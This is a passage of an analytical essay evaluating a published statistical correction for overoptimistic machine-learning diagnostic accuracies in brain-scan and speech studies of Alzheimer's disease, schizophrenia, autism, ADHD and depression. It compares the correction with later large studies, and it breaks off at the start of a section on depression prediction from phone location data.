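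The search uses a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II, which Saidi and colleagues start with 40 candidate sets of parameters. In each of 200 to 500 generations, the algorithm creates ten new candidates by mixing and altering old ones, then keeps the best. Because candidates must match both the means and the variances, the search produces a set of compromises in which a better match to the means comes with a worse match to the variances. Saidi and colleagues choose among these based on the match to the means. If they simply take the candidate with the smallest error in the means, the variances guide the search but have little effect on the answer.

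To set the thresholds, Saidi and colleagues first use quantile regression to fit a line below which about a tenth of the studies fall, and discard everything under it as outliers. They then put the sample sizes in order and, for each neighbouring pair, use the lowest accuracy reported as the threshold.

In theory, discarding the lowest tenth of results does no harm if the model is right, even though it seems to add to the publication bias already in the literature. If a bell curve is already missing its lower part, cutting off more leaves the same kind of curve, and the formula corrects for the new cut-off as well as it did for the old one. Problems arise if publication doesn't follow a sharp threshold.

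To estimate the uncertainty, they use bootstrapping: they draw studies at random from the meta-analysis, with replacement, fit the curve to that sample, and repeat this 10,000 times. The spread of the curves gives a 95% confidence interval. This interval accounts for chance in which studies the meta-analysis includes, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. The samples also can't contain an accuracy lower than the lowest one in the meta-analysis, so the intervals probably understate the uncertainty about the thresholds.

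### Tests on simulated studies

In a simulation the true learning curve is known, so one can check whether the method finds it. Saidi and colleagues ran two kinds.

In the first, they drew accuracies from their own equation. They simulated 100 teams at each of various sample sizes between 20 and 1,000, deleted the results below a threshold, and fitted the model to the rest without giving it the threshold. The estimated curves were close to the true ones for the two parameter sets above and for five more in the supplement, with limiting accuracies from 60% to 90%.

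Passing this test shows that the algebra and the search work when every assumption holds and there are many studies, but not that real teams behave as the equation assumes. The test also leaves out values of β between −0.5 and 0, where accuracy is still rising slowly at the largest sample sizes and the limiting accuracy is hardest to estimate. In all seven parameter sets, β lies between −0.57 and −0.95, so the learning curve flattens fairly quickly.

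The second simulation is more interesting because the overfitting comes from actual model training. Saidi and colleagues generated artificial people with ten features and a label for ill or healthy. They used two problems. In the first, according to the supplement, the label depends on 0.8 times one feature, minus 0.3 times another, plus random noise. The other eight features don't affect the label. If the features are independent and have the same spread as the noise variable, no model can label more than about 78% of people correctly. The second problem uses a more complicated formula with five relevant features.

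Twenty simulated teams then made the same mistake, a form of leakage. Each chose its features before splitting its data into 70% for training and 30% for testing. The simulation reported only accuracies above a threshold. To find the true curve, Saidi and colleagues trained models at each sample size without the mistake or the threshold, and averaged their accuracies over 100 repetitions. The estimated curve was again close to the true one on both problems.

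Here the inflation may not have followed ζn^(−0.5), and the curve may not have been a power law. With 30% of the data used for testing, the noise was probably also larger than the cap on c1 allows. It is mildly reassuring that the method still worked.

Still, this was an easy test. Picking from ten features leaves much less room for overfitting than picking from the hundreds or thousands that speech researchers extract. All twenty teams had the same kind of patients, and the threshold was as sharp as the model assumes. There were also up to twenty published results at each sample size, very unlike the literature the method is meant for.

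### Most sample sizes have one study

In the supplement, Saidi and colleagues prove that the average accuracy before selection is identifiable, meaning that enough published results would determine its value. The proof assumes that the measured accuracies follow a normal distribution and that the cut-off for publication is sharp, but the cut-off can be unknown. Under these assumptions, a high average with little selection produces a different distribution of published results than a low average with a lot of selection.

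The theorem requires a certain number of published results, M, at every sample size:

M = poly(1/ρ) × Õ(1/ε²)

ε is the permitted error, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and ρ is the smallest share of results that gets over the threshold. The notation hides constants and slowly growing factors, so the formula gives no actual number of studies. It does show that halving the error takes about four times as many studies, and that the requirement grows when selection is harsh. With M results at each size, the estimated average and variance are within the permitted error at least 99% of the time.

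Real meta-analyses, however, have few studies at each sample size. The brain-scan list for Alzheimer's disease has 31 studies at 25 different sample sizes, and 20 of those sizes have a single study. In the autism list, only two of the 17 studies share a sample size. In the ADHD list, all 20 studies have different sizes. A single result has no variance to match, so the second condition of the fit has no data for ADHD.

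The theorem gives a sufficient number of studies, which may be far more than necessary. It treats each sample size separately, while the fit uses one curve for all of them, so a study of 100 people also helps to estimate the curve at 90 and 110. Saidi and colleagues say that the theory gives limited insight into how many studies they need.

Borrowing from neighbours doesn't help much with the thresholds, though, because each one depends on the lowest of two or three results. For the studies of 50 people in the table, where the true threshold is 80%, the lower of two published results will be about 83% on average. The correction is extremely sensitive to this small error. If the noise stays the same, a published mean of 85% and a threshold of 83% imply an average before selection of about 62%, when the correct figure is 78%. The actual fit is unlikely to be that far off, since it has to suit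 every sample size at once, but thresholds that are too high will tend to make it correct too much.

The procedure also doesn't ensure that the thresholds fall as sample size increases, as they should under the model. In the Alzheimer's list, before outliers are removed, the lower of the two results is 77% for the neighbouring studies of 280 and 299 people, but 87% for those of 370 and 380.

The theorem also covers only the average before selection, which still includes overfitting. The fit can separate the learning curve, αn^β, from overfitting, ζn^(−0.5), only if the two terms have different shapes. If β is exactly −0.5, they have the same shape, and the fit can estimate only the sum of α and ζ. For example, α = −0.5 with ζ = 0.3 and α = −1 with ζ = 0.8 would then give identical published results, but the true accuracies at 50 people would differ by 7 points. The proof assumes that β stays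 away from −0.5, but the fitting procedure does not enforce this, as stated in the journal version.

The limiting accuracy, A, would not be affected by that confusion, but it describes studies of infinite size. The second parameter set has a limit of 75%. Another curve within the permitted ranges, with A = 1, α = −0.5 and β = −0.1, stays within 2 percentage points of the second set's curve from 20 to 1,000 people, but its limit is 100%. A meta-analysis of studies in that range could not distinguish the two curves. The curve's height at sample sizes researchers have used is a much safer estimate than A, but Saidi and colleagues report A for each condition in their results table.

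### Soft thresholds and varied studies

The model uses a hard threshold for publication, but in practice a weak result may still be published because a student needs a thesis chapter or a journal's editors like the topic. Saidi and colleagues list the threshold as a limitation and say they remove the lowest results so that the data fit it more closely.

That fix can fail even with unlimited data. For example, teams with 50 people might publish every result of 80% or more, as before, but also a quarter of the results below that. The average before selection is still 78%, and the published average is now 82%. If we remove the lowest tenth of the published results, set the threshold at that point, and apply the formula with the right amount of noise, the estimate is 82%. The correction removes none of the 4 points that selection added, because the lowest published results make it look as if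 few results are missing. A soft threshold therefore leads to too little correction, whereas a threshold based on two or three studies leads to too much.

Psychologists have more experience with models of this kind. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) discusses earlier simulations in which some methods could detect publication bias when every nonsignificant result was missing. The methods did much worse when even 10% of those results were in the literature, especially if the studies differed from one another. Schimmack also ran new simulations of selection models, which assume that true effects follow a bell curve and that nonsignificant results are less likely to be published. The models' confidence intervals contained the true amount of bias only about half the time. Schimmack recommends a rival method that he helped to develop. Psychology's significance threshold is also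 more definite than "accuracy high enough to publish", which suggests that the problem is, if anything, worse for accuracies.

Researchers may keep working on a model that performs poorly instead of leaving the result unpublished. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a post on the blog AI Snake Oil, describes researchers who assume that they made a mistake when a model performs poorly and keep adjusting it, but accept a good result without much suspicion. Saidi and colleagues' equation assumes that every team at a given sample size has the same average overfitting, and that selection for publication happens afterwards. If disappointing results lead to more tuning, overfitting and selection are no longer separate steps, and the accuracies before selection no longer form a simple bell curve.

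The model's least defensible assumption seems to be that one learning curve describes a whole field. A learning curve ordinarily describes one kind of model in one population. Saidi and colleagues extend it to the average of all models for a condition, whatever the type of scan, the algorithm or the severity of the illness. Differences between studies then have to be explained by the noise term, which shrinks as sample size grows. In the ADHD list, nine studies have more than 400 people. Their accuracies range from 54% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 11 points, but the model allows a standard deviation of at most 2.4 points for studies of that size. Some of these teams must have had an easier task or a better method than others, or made a worse mistake. The equation has no term for such differences, although random-effects meta-analyses usually include one.

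The model also has no term for larger studies including patients who are harder to classify. If these patients cause part of the fall in accuracy, the fit will still attribute that part to overfitting and publication bias, because the model's learning curve can only rise. A small study that correctly reports 88% for severely ill patients at one clinic would count as overoptimistic. The method assumes that overfitting and publication bias explain the pattern, so its results can't be evidence that they do.

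### Leakage that does not shrink with sample size

In June 2024 one of the researchers described the preprint in the comments under the AI Snake Oil post. A reader objected that not all leakage depends on the sample size, n. Reusing a test set or selecting features on all the data inflates accuracy by an amount that shrinks as n^(−0.5). But if a model uses information "from the future", such as a drug that doctors prescribe only after making the diagnosis, the inflation is about the same with 100 patients as with 100,000.

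The reply argued that the models in these meta-analyses recognise a patient's present condition, so they are unlikely to contain information from the future. It added that accuracy falls as sample size increases, which is evidence that the bias depends on sample size.

The first point is fair but limited, because the objection doesn't depend on information from the future. If patients were scanned on a different machine or recorded in a different room, a model that diagnoses a present illness can pick up on that difference, and adding participants won't fix the problem. The second point is weaker. A falling line suggests that some of the inflation shrinks as studies grow, but it can't rule out additional inflation that is the same at every study size, because that would raise the whole line without changing its slope.

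The journal version concedes most of this. The preprint attributed the inflation to data leakage in general, while the journal version mostly discusses overfitting and says that the n^(−0.5) rule is mainly about test-set reuse. It adds that the rule fails when a model has access to a proxy variable (a feature that stands in for the answer), because sample size then matters little.

Later outside work gives the rule some support for test-set reuse. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared leaky and clean versions of the same analysis on 2,047 public datasets, and in one experiment varied the sample size from 50 to 10,000. When researchers chose a model by its test results, the part of the inflation due to chance shrank as 1/√n. The gain from picking the luckiest random seed had vanished by 5,000 cases. Choosing among different models still brought a gain at 100,000, which Roth attributes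 to some models really being better. The datasets were general tables rather than brain scans or speech, and Roth measured AUC, but the mechanism is the one ζn^(−0.5) is meant to describe. Other faults, such as copies of the same case in the training and test data, worked differently.

If a leak makes every study in a field overstate its accuracy by 5 points, whatever the study's size, the published results will look the same as those of a field whose limiting accuracy is 5 points higher. If the limiting accuracy is really 78%, the model will estimate 83% with an equally narrow confidence interval, and adding more studies with the same leak won't correct the estimate.

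## Estimated overoptimism in Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia, autism and ADHD

Saidi and colleagues applied their correction to seven sets of published accuracies. Four sets come from the brain-scan studies in Arbabshirani and colleagues' 2017 review, two from speech studies, and one from Vabalas and colleagues' collection of autism studies, which use several kinds of data. All the models separate people with a condition from healthy people.

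The table shows the limiting accuracy that the correction gives for each set. For the brain-scan sets, it also shows two plain averages calculated from the study lists in the supplement.

| Condition and data | Limiting accuracy | 95% interval | Mean of all studies | Mean of studies with over 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, brain scans | 88% | 84–96% | 90% | 84% |
| Schizophrenia, brain scans | 73% | 70–81% | about 80% | about 73% |
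| Autism, brain scans | 87% | 80–93% | 87% | 82% |
| ADHD, brain scans | 59% | 50–68% | 76% | 69% |
| Alzheimer's disease, speech | 79% | 75–83% | – | – |
| Other cognitive impairment, speech | 76% | 71–86% | – | – |
| Autism, mixed data | 72% | 65–77% | – | – |

The plain means include the lowest tenth of studies, which Saidi and colleagues discarded before fitting. The correction lowers the plain mean by about 2 points for Alzheimer's disease, 7 for schizophrenia, 17 for ADHD and nothing for autism. The plain mean falls outside the 95% interval only for ADHD. In the other three brain-scan fields, the correction is too imprecise to show that the limit differs from the plain mean.

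### Small studies are further off than the table suggests

Subtracting the limit from the mean understates how overoptimistic small studies are. A team with 50 participants has too little training data to reach the limit, so its model's true accuracy should be lower. In the earlier worked example, the published mean for studies of 50 people was 7 points above the limit but 13 points above the true accuracy.

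The plain mean also mixes small studies with large ones. Thirteen of the 31 Alzheimer's studies had 60 people or fewer, and their mean reported accuracy is 94%. Even if their models had already reached the 88% limit, that mean would be 6 points too high. If the learning curve is slow (α = −0.5 and β = −0.5, which the search allows), true accuracy at that sample size is about 80% and the overoptimism is about 14 points.

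Saidi and colleagues plot the fitted curves but don't print α and β for each field, so readers can't get the overoptimism at a given study size from their tables. In the journal version, they write that the vast majority of the Alzheimer's studies, for both scans and speech, are above the upper confidence band of the corrected curve. For the scans, this implies that the corrected curve is well below 88% at the study sizes most teams used.

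The results of the large studies are harder to reconcile with the estimates. In the model, overfitting and selective publication can only raise the average published accuracy, so large studies should average at least as high as the learning curve. Yet the eight Alzheimer's studies with more than 200 people average 84%, 4 points below the limit, and the four large autism studies average 5 points below theirs. Similarly, for speech, the regression line for the mixed impairment group had already fallen to 70% at 300 people, below the corrected limit of 76%.

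There are two innocent explanations: the curve may still be rising at a few hundred people, and discarding the lowest results raises the average that the model is fitted to. Without the two lowest of the eight large Alzheimer's studies, the other six average 87%. In autism, the problem is more that there are so few results to fit. The four large studies reported 70%, 77%, 90% and 91%, so a curve that passes near two of them must miss the others.

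### Is 59% believable for ADHD?

ADHD has by far the largest correction. Accuracy in the listed studies clearly falls as sample size grows, from an average of 82% in the 11 studies with 110 people or fewer to 69% in the nine with more than 400. The estimated limit is another 10 points lower, and its interval extends down to 50%, which is both chance level and the lowest value allowed in the search.

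The estimate is hard to reconcile with the model's own assumptions. If the limit were 59% and every team overfitted as much as the search allows, studies of this size would average about 63% before teams chose which to publish. In the model, chance typically moves the result of such a large study by 2 points at most, so teams would have to leave more than 99 in 100 large studies unpublished to raise the average to 69%.

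Much of this is due to one study of 1,177 people that reported 90%. Without it, the other eight average 66%, but for the model to be right, teams would still have to publish only about one large study in six. The top of the interval, 68%, fits the large studies without assuming any unpublished results, so it seems a better guess than 59%. One would also expect an overcorrection when each threshold rests on only two studies.

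The nine large studies aren't independent either, because seven of them appeared in a single volume of *Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience* and probably analysed many of the same shared scans. The accuracies in those seven still range from 54% to 74%, which shows how much the choice of method matters. The probable overlap also means that the fall from 82% to 69% is largely a comparison between small samples from various clinics and what may be one pooled collection, whose children may have been harder to classify.

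### The large Alzheimer's study used about 1,000 people

Saidi and colleagues checked their estimates by comparing three of the limits with large studies published after the 2017 review. For Alzheimer's disease, they list an accuracy of 91% and a sample size of 85,721. With a sample that large, chance error and reuse of a test set would hardly affect the measured accuracy.

The 85,721 are scans, however, from 50,876 people, and most of them were unrelated to diagnosing Alzheimer's. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A practical Alzheimer's disease classifier via brain imaging-based deep learning*, gathered them from 34 datasets, including large studies of American adolescents and British adults. They first trained a neural network to tell a person's sex from a scan, because nearly every dataset records sex. It was right 94.9% of the time. They then kept the network's lower layers, which detect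 general features of a brain scan, and trained a smaller model on top of them to recognise Alzheimer's disease.

That second step used 6,857 scans, or 8% of the total, from 380 patients and 698 healthy people. The relevant sample size is therefore 1,078 people. Pre-training on other scans may well have improved the model, but it didn't increase the number of patients in the test.

Lu and colleagues tested the model carefully. They split the data by site, so that they always tested it on scans from sites it had not seen during the Alzheimer's training, and they kept all scans of one person on the same side of each split. The model's accuracy was 90.9%. On three other datasets, it was 94.5%, 93.6% and 91.1%. Two of these datasets, including the one with the highest accuracy, were not among the 34 used for pre-training.

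So there is good evidence that a model can recognise established Alzheimer's disease from scans about nine times in ten. *Machine Learning and Novel Biomarkers for the Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* reports that a model Qiu and colleagues trained on 417 people had an AUC of 0.996 on the original dataset and 0.974, 0.876 and 0.954 on three others. AUCs can't be compared directly with accuracies, but these also suggest that most of the performance carries over to data from other places.

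The 90.9% accuracy is a weaker check on the correction for two reasons. It is the share of scans classified correctly, and 68% of the scans came from healthy people, so calling every scan healthy would score 68%. The scans also come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running research project whose data many teams share. At least five of the 31 earlier studies list that project among their authors, so the later result partly reuses data from the volunteers behind the published accuracies.

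The patients were also relatively easy to tell from the healthy volunteers. Diagnosis is most in doubt for people with mild cognitive impairment. When Lu and colleagues applied the model to this group, it flagged 65.2% of those who later developed Alzheimer's disease and 20.6% of those who did not, so the average of sensitivity and specificity was about 72%.

### The schizophrenia and autism comparisons

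For schizophrenia, the later study is *Discriminating schizophrenia using recurrent neural network applied on time courses* (Yan, Calhoun and colleagues, 2019). It used functional MRI, which tracks changes in brain activity, from 558 patients and 542 healthy people at seven sites in China. The network analysed this activity as a sequence over time. Its accuracy was 83.2% in cross-validation with all sites mixed together, and 80.2% when it was trained on six sites and tested on the seventh.

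Saidi and colleagues use the second figure, which is just inside their interval of 70% to 81%, whereas the first is outside it. Their choice is defensible because testing on an unseen site better measures how a model would perform elsewhere. But most of the studies in the 2017 review did not test that way, and cross-validation on pooled data is closer to what a typical team reports.

The seven sites were also more alike than seven hospitals chosen at random. The same experts set up the scanning protocols at all of them, and every participant was Han Chinese, right-handed and between 18 and 45. A less uniform sample might have given a lower figure. For instance, Vieira and colleagues' accuracies for first-episode psychosis were at most just above 70%, although their task was different because they used scans of brain anatomy instead of activity. If Saidi and colleagues had still chosen that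 study as their comparison, the correction for schizophrenia would have looked about right or even too small.

The autism comparison is a deep-learning study of 1,026 people by Prasad and colleagues (2022), which reported 75% accuracy. That is 12 percentage points below the estimated limit and 5 below the bottom of the interval, too large a difference to be chance in a study of this size.

### Does the correction beat the plain mean?

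Saidi and colleagues note that the Alzheimer's and schizophrenia results fall within their confidence intervals. But the intervals are 11 to 13 points wide, and the uncorrected means fall within them too. A fairer test is whether the corrected estimate or the uncorrected mean was closer to the later study's result.

For Alzheimer's disease, the plain mean differs from the later result by about 1 point and the corrected limit by 3. For schizophrenia, the mean is almost exactly right and the limit is 7 points too low. For autism, both are 12 points too high. The correction therefore did worse than the plain mean for two conditions and no better for autism. Averaging only the studies with more than 200 people is off by 7 or 8 points for each condition, which is better for autism and no better for the other two.

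Three cases are too few to rank these methods, and the plain mean may have performed well by chance. It combines accuracies from small studies, which are probably too high, with accuracies from large studies, which may be too low because their models or patients differed. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel in other fields.

Another defence of the correction is that it estimates something different from what later papers report. The limit describes an average model, while a later paper usually reports the best one its team could build. Yan and colleagues compared their network with three classic algorithms and eight other deep-learning models, so we should expect their result to be somewhat above the average for the field. But the limit also assumes unlimited training data, and a study of 1,100 people should fall short of it. Nobody has measured either of these opposing effects,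 so the later accuracies can't confirm the limits to within a few points.

A more informative test would use a field where the corrected accuracy and the plain mean differ greatly. ADHD is the obvious candidate, with a corrected accuracy of 59% and a mean of 76%, but Saidi and colleagues give no later large study for it. They also give none for speech or the mixed autism data, and note that large studies are often unavailable.

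### Two readings of the autism result

Saidi and colleagues suggest that a better model could exceed the 75% in the large autism study. This is possible, since one team's network is not the best anyone could build, and many methods remain untried in autism research.

Alternatively, the correction may have been too small. It did not lower the plain mean, even though 13 of the 17 published studies had fewer than 120 people and averaged 88%. The two large studies that reported 90% and 91% would have made it hard to estimate a much lower limit with any method. If those two results were inflated, perhaps by data leakage whose effect doesn't shrink with sample size, the correction could not have detected it.

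Saidi and colleagues' own estimate from mixed data supports this second reading. It puts the limit for autism at 72%, with an interval of 65% to 77%. This interval doesn't overlap with the one for brain scans, so either scans detect autism far better than the methods in the mixed collection do, or at least one of the estimates is wrong. The 75% from the later brain-scan study is within the mixed-data interval but outside the brain-scan one.

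More training data is unlikely to close the gap. Suppose the average model is 75% accurate when trained on 1,026 people, and its accuracy would approach 87% with unlimited data. If accuracy follows a power law and a model trained on 50 people does no worse than chance, reaching 85% would take at least 125,000 people. Reaching 87% would therefore probably require better algorithms or better scans.

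The wider literature is also more consistent with a correction that was too small. According to *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages*, the accuracy of brain-scan models for autism ranges from 60% to 90%, depending on the sample size, the kind of cross-validation and the brain features used, and no reliable biological marker for autism exists yet. *Leveraging AI-Driven Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Early Detection and Social Function Prediction*, a review of the same field, reports that many promising results from small studies have not been replicated in independent samples. Neither paper gives a figure for the best achievable accuracy, so they don't rule out 87%, but it looks near the top of the published range rather than typical.

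Another problem with the first reading is that low results can never count against the correction, because a later accuracy inside the interval is taken to confirm it and one below the interval is taken to mean that the later model needs work. Saidi and colleagues would need to say in advance what result from a large, well-run study would show that their estimate was too high.

### Reviews of autism and ADHD detection from 2026

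Newer reviews still report high accuracies. Wang, Luo and Wen (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder*, pooled 26 studies that used questionnaires, video, eye tracking, brain waves, health records and other data. They excluded studies based mainly on brain MRI because they wanted methods cheap enough for screening. The pooled sensitivity of 90.8% and specificity of 86.8% average to 89%, which is above Saidi and colleagues' limit of 72% for autism from mixed data.

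Methods may have improved, and the two collections don't cover the same kinds of data. But Wang and colleagues' own checks suggest that 89% is too high. Several studies drew on the same databases or group of children. When Wang and colleagues kept only one study from each overlapping group, 21 remained, and the average of sensitivity and specificity fell to 86%. They rated 23 of the 26 studies at high risk of bias for how the studies selected patients, and 18 for how they ran or tested the model. In 17 studies, the figures come from fewer than 100 people each. The smallest test had 12 people, six of them autistic.

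Three of the largest studies in the review used records of the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), a structured assessment that clinicians use to diagnose autism. A model that predicts the diagnosis from ADOS answers uses some of the same evidence as the diagnosis itself, so it should be accurate at any sample size. One of these studies also had 789 autistic people but only 18 others from whom to estimate specificity.

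This may explain an odd result in the review. Small studies reported significantly better performance than large ones across the 21 non-overlapping studies, and the effect was strong (p < 0.001), but they did not across all 26 (p = 0.50). Three of the five excluded studies are large, with 627 to 7,393 people, and two of those three used ADOS records. A few large studies with easy tasks can obscure a fall in accuracy among the rest. However, among the 16 studies with a clearly defined diagnosis, small ones tended to do worse (p = 0.075). Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent evidence of a small-study effect, which is fair because the direction of the effect depends on which studies are included.

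The results from external validation are also inconclusive. The five studies that tested a model on independent data had a pooled sensitivity of 94.0% and specificity of 85.6%, about as good as the cross-validated studies. But two of the five used ADOS records. Another calculated its figures from only 135 of the 425 children who completed the study, which is little evidence of how accurate the model would be for all of them.

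*Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (Walle and Bargshady, 2026) reviews 25 studies that combine several kinds of data, such as brain scans, heart rate, movement and eye tracking. Several studies reported accuracies above 80%, and one video-based model reached 98.67%. Saidi and colleagues' interval for accuracy in detecting ADHD from brain scans has an upper limit of 68%. Adding behavioural data to brain scans could plausibly raise accuracy a good deal, because doctors diagnose ADHD from behaviour.

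The review gives little reason to trust the high figures, though. Most of the studies had fewer than 100 participants, and few tested their model on an independent group. Walle and Bargshady found that teams often chose their features on the full dataset before cross-validation. Few papers made clear whether they had kept all of a person's recordings together in either the training set or the test set. The review doesn't count how many studies made each mistake, and the reviewers could not obtain the full text of 79 of the 135 potentially eligible papers. It therefore can't show how far accuracy would drop if teams avoided these faults, or whether combining data beats the 69% that the large brain-scan studies averaged.

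## Later large studies of depression and COVID-19 detection

Depression is a harder test of the published accuracies than Alzheimer's disease, because its effects on the brain are small and doctors diagnose it from what patients tell them. The later studies of depression are also better, and several include more than a thousand patients. However, a lower accuracy in a later study measures overoptimism only if the patients, diagnoses and models were comparable to those in the earlier studies.

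### Depression from brain scans

*Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Depression* (Kambeitz, Cabral and colleagues, 2017) pooled 33 samples with 912 patients and 894 healthy people, or about 28 patients per sample. Sensitivity was 77% and specificity 78%. The average of the two was 70% for structural MRI, 76% for scans during a task and 84% for resting-state scans, which record brain activity while a person lies still. It was 90% for diffusion imaging, which maps nerve fibres, but that figure comes from six samples with 135 patients.

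Kambeitz and colleagues found no link between accuracy and sample size, and their funnel plot was symmetrical (p = 0.69), so the usual warning signs of inflated accuracy were missing. But all the studies were small, as they note, so these checks couldn't show how the results of large studies would differ. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* showed, by resampling depression scans, that small test sets can produce almost any accuracy by chance.

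In *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder* (2024), Winter, Blanke and colleagues studied 1,801 people, 856 of whom had current or past major depression. They trained and tested about 4 million models on several kinds of scan and on genetic data. Accuracies ranged from 48% to 62%, so even the best was 15 percentage points below the pooled 77%.

In a 2023 preprint of the same study, Winter and colleagues describe the design in more detail. Two German sites followed the same protocol, matched their scanner settings and diagnosed patients with a structured clinical interview. Cross-validation had two layers, one for tuning the models and one for measuring their performance, so no model was tuned on the roughly 180 people used to test it. The best model for a single kind of scan used resting-state connections between brain regions. Its balanced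 accuracy was 61.5%, 22 points below the pooled resting-state figure. Combining all the kinds of scan didn't improve accuracy.

Most of the 15-point drop probably reflects overoptimism in the early studies. The models are not a likely cause, since they were at least as varied as the earlier ones, although Winter and colleagues didn't try deep learning. Milder illness is a more plausible cause, because about 30% of the patients were in remission and the average score on the Hamilton scale of depressive symptoms was 9.4, which doctors usually count as mild. The models also misclassified severely ill patients less often, but that correlation was weak (at most 0.2 in size), and accuracy still didn't rise above 62% when Winter and colleagues kept only the 599 acutely ill patients. Kambeitz and colleagues had also found no effect of Hamilton score on accuracy. If anything, 62% slightly overstates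 the models' accuracy, since it is the best result from a very large search.

Another defence of brain scans is that clinicians often disagree about who is depressed, so even a perfect model would seem to make mistakes. Winter and colleagues took a low published estimate of the diagnosis's reliability, 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and calculated that their best resting-state model would score 72% against error-free diagnoses. They call the likely effect of better reliability minor, which understates a gain of 10 points. However, structured interviews should be more reliable than 0.28, which would make the gain smaller. The early studies also relied on fallible diagnoses and still reported 77%, so unreliable diagnosis can't explain the gap.

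Two questionnaires detected depression more accurately than any of the scans. Balanced accuracy was 70.5% using only answers about childhood maltreatment and 70.6% using only answers about current social support. Depression may affect how people remember their childhood or judge their friends, so these results don't show that maltreatment or a lack of support causes depression. But questionnaires are cheap, so a brain scan would have to be more accurate to be worth using.

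### Scanner differences that give away the diagnosis

Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning*, used structural brain scans from 5,365 people in 30 cohorts. The scans came from ENIGMA, an international consortium that pools brain-imaging data. Software reduced each scan to 152 measurements of the thickness, area or volume of brain regions.

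When the training and test data both included people from every cohort, the best model had a balanced accuracy of 64%. When tested on whole cohorts excluded from training, the models scored between 50% and 53%, where 50% is chance. Belov and colleagues then applied ComBat, a statistical method that adjusts each site's measurements to a common average and spread. With this adjustment, models trained and tested on people from every cohort scored about 52%, 18 points below the pooled figure for structural MRI.

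A model can use differences between scanners to predict a diagnosis because the cohorts had very different shares of patients. Four contained only patients, while 25% of people in the largest were depressed. Suppose a rule ignored the brain scans and labelled everyone depressed in cohorts with an above-average share of patients, and everyone else healthy. Based on the published cohort sizes, its balanced accuracy would be 67%, higher than that of any model Belov and colleagues trained on the full data. When they balanced the numbers of patients and healthy people within each cohort, accuracy fell from 61% to 53%.

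ComBat had an even larger effect on accuracy in distinguishing patients taking antidepressants from healthy people, where balanced accuracy fell from 72% to 53%. A team that ran only the analysis without ComBat would have appeared to confirm the early structural results in a sample of nearly 4,000 people.

Belov and colleagues acknowledge that ComBat may also remove real differences between patients and healthy people, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on ComBat. Models also scored close to chance on new cohorts when ComBat wasn't used, and accuracy was between 50% and 55% for models trained and tested within single large cohorts.

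Scanner differences probably don't explain most of the early figures, because a sample of about 50 people usually comes from one scanner. Such differences are mainly a problem for large studies, which have to pool data from many hospitals.

### Attempts to restore a higher figure

Several newer studies tried other models or other scans. *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* (Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner et al., 2025) used a deep neural network on much finer maps of the brain's surface, again from ENIGMA. Three other studies used resting-state scans, which had looked more promising in the meta-analysis: *Functional connectivity signatures of major depressive disorder* (Gallo, El-Gazzar et al., 2023), *Multi‐Site Transfer Classification of Major Depressive Disorder* (Su, Qin et al., 2026), and *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping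 of major depression for precision mental health* (Zheng, Lu et al., 2026).

The table gives balanced accuracy for the first three studies and plain accuracy for the last two. The range for Gallo and colleagues in the final column comes from training on one collection of scans and testing on another.

| Study | Scans | People | Sites mixed | Unseen sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belov and colleagues, best models | Structural | 5,365 | 64% | 53% |
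| Goya-Maldonado and colleagues, deep network | Structural | 7,012 | 58% | 51% |
| Gallo and colleagues | Resting-state | 3,377 | 61% | 53–56% |
| Su and colleagues | Resting-state | 3,335 | 66% | 62% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Resting-state | 1,604 | – | 73% |

The large studies consistently show that models using structural scans barely beat chance at a new hospital. Models using resting-state scans do somewhat better. These scans clearly contain usable information, since Gallo and colleagues' models identified a person's sex from them with 73% to 81% accuracy using the same methods.

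The 73% from Zheng and colleagues is the best evidence for a higher figure, though still 11 points below the pooled 84%. It is hard to reconcile with the results of Gallo and colleagues, who used scans from the same Chinese collection, REST-meta-MDD. Zheng and colleagues used a different network and a smaller selection of participants. Their patients also had on average 1.6 fewer years of education than the healthy group, and they deliberately kept differences linked to education when applying ComBat. If years of education follow a bell curve in each group, education alone would classify about 59% of people correctly. A model can infer education from a scan only imperfectly, so education is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

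Zheng and colleagues also tested their model on a Japanese cohort of 446 people and highlight its sensitivity of 78%. Sensitivity alone is weak evidence, because a model that labels everyone as depressed has a sensitivity of 100%.

Su and colleagues report a headline accuracy of 70.1%. A model trained at the other sites reached 62.1% at a site excluded from its training. Further training on some of that site's own patients raised the average to 66.8%. This gain is believable, and the figure is relevant to a hospital that can supply its own diagnosed patients. The last 3.4 points came from choosing, for each site, the point in training when accuracy was highest, which looks like overfitting to the test data.

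Jiang, Brianceau and colleagues (2026), in *Applying machine-learning and deep-learning to predict depression from brain MRI*, largely avoided the scanner problem by using standardised scans from UK Biobank, a British research collection. They trained their models on 4,921 people and tested them on 2,422 others. The AUC was 0.57 for a linear model and 0.53 for a deep network. A genetic score did better, at 0.65.

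Jiang and colleagues also estimated the best performance that a model based on grey matter could achieve. Grey matter accounted for about 6% of the variation in who had depression, which implies a maximum AUC of 0.64. This is a direct estimate of the learning curve's limit, at least for linear models. If the model's scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.64 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 60%. The estimate is rough because the 6% has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. It may also be too low for people who are currently ill, because the study identified patients from hospital records that could date from years before or after the scan.

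### Depression from phone location

*Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (Müller, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same procedure to two groups, 57 students at one university and 5,262 people across the United States. Both groups used the same app, which asked about their mood and symptoms over 14 days while their phones recorded where they went. The researchers then used models to distinguish people with at least mild depressive symptoms from people with none.

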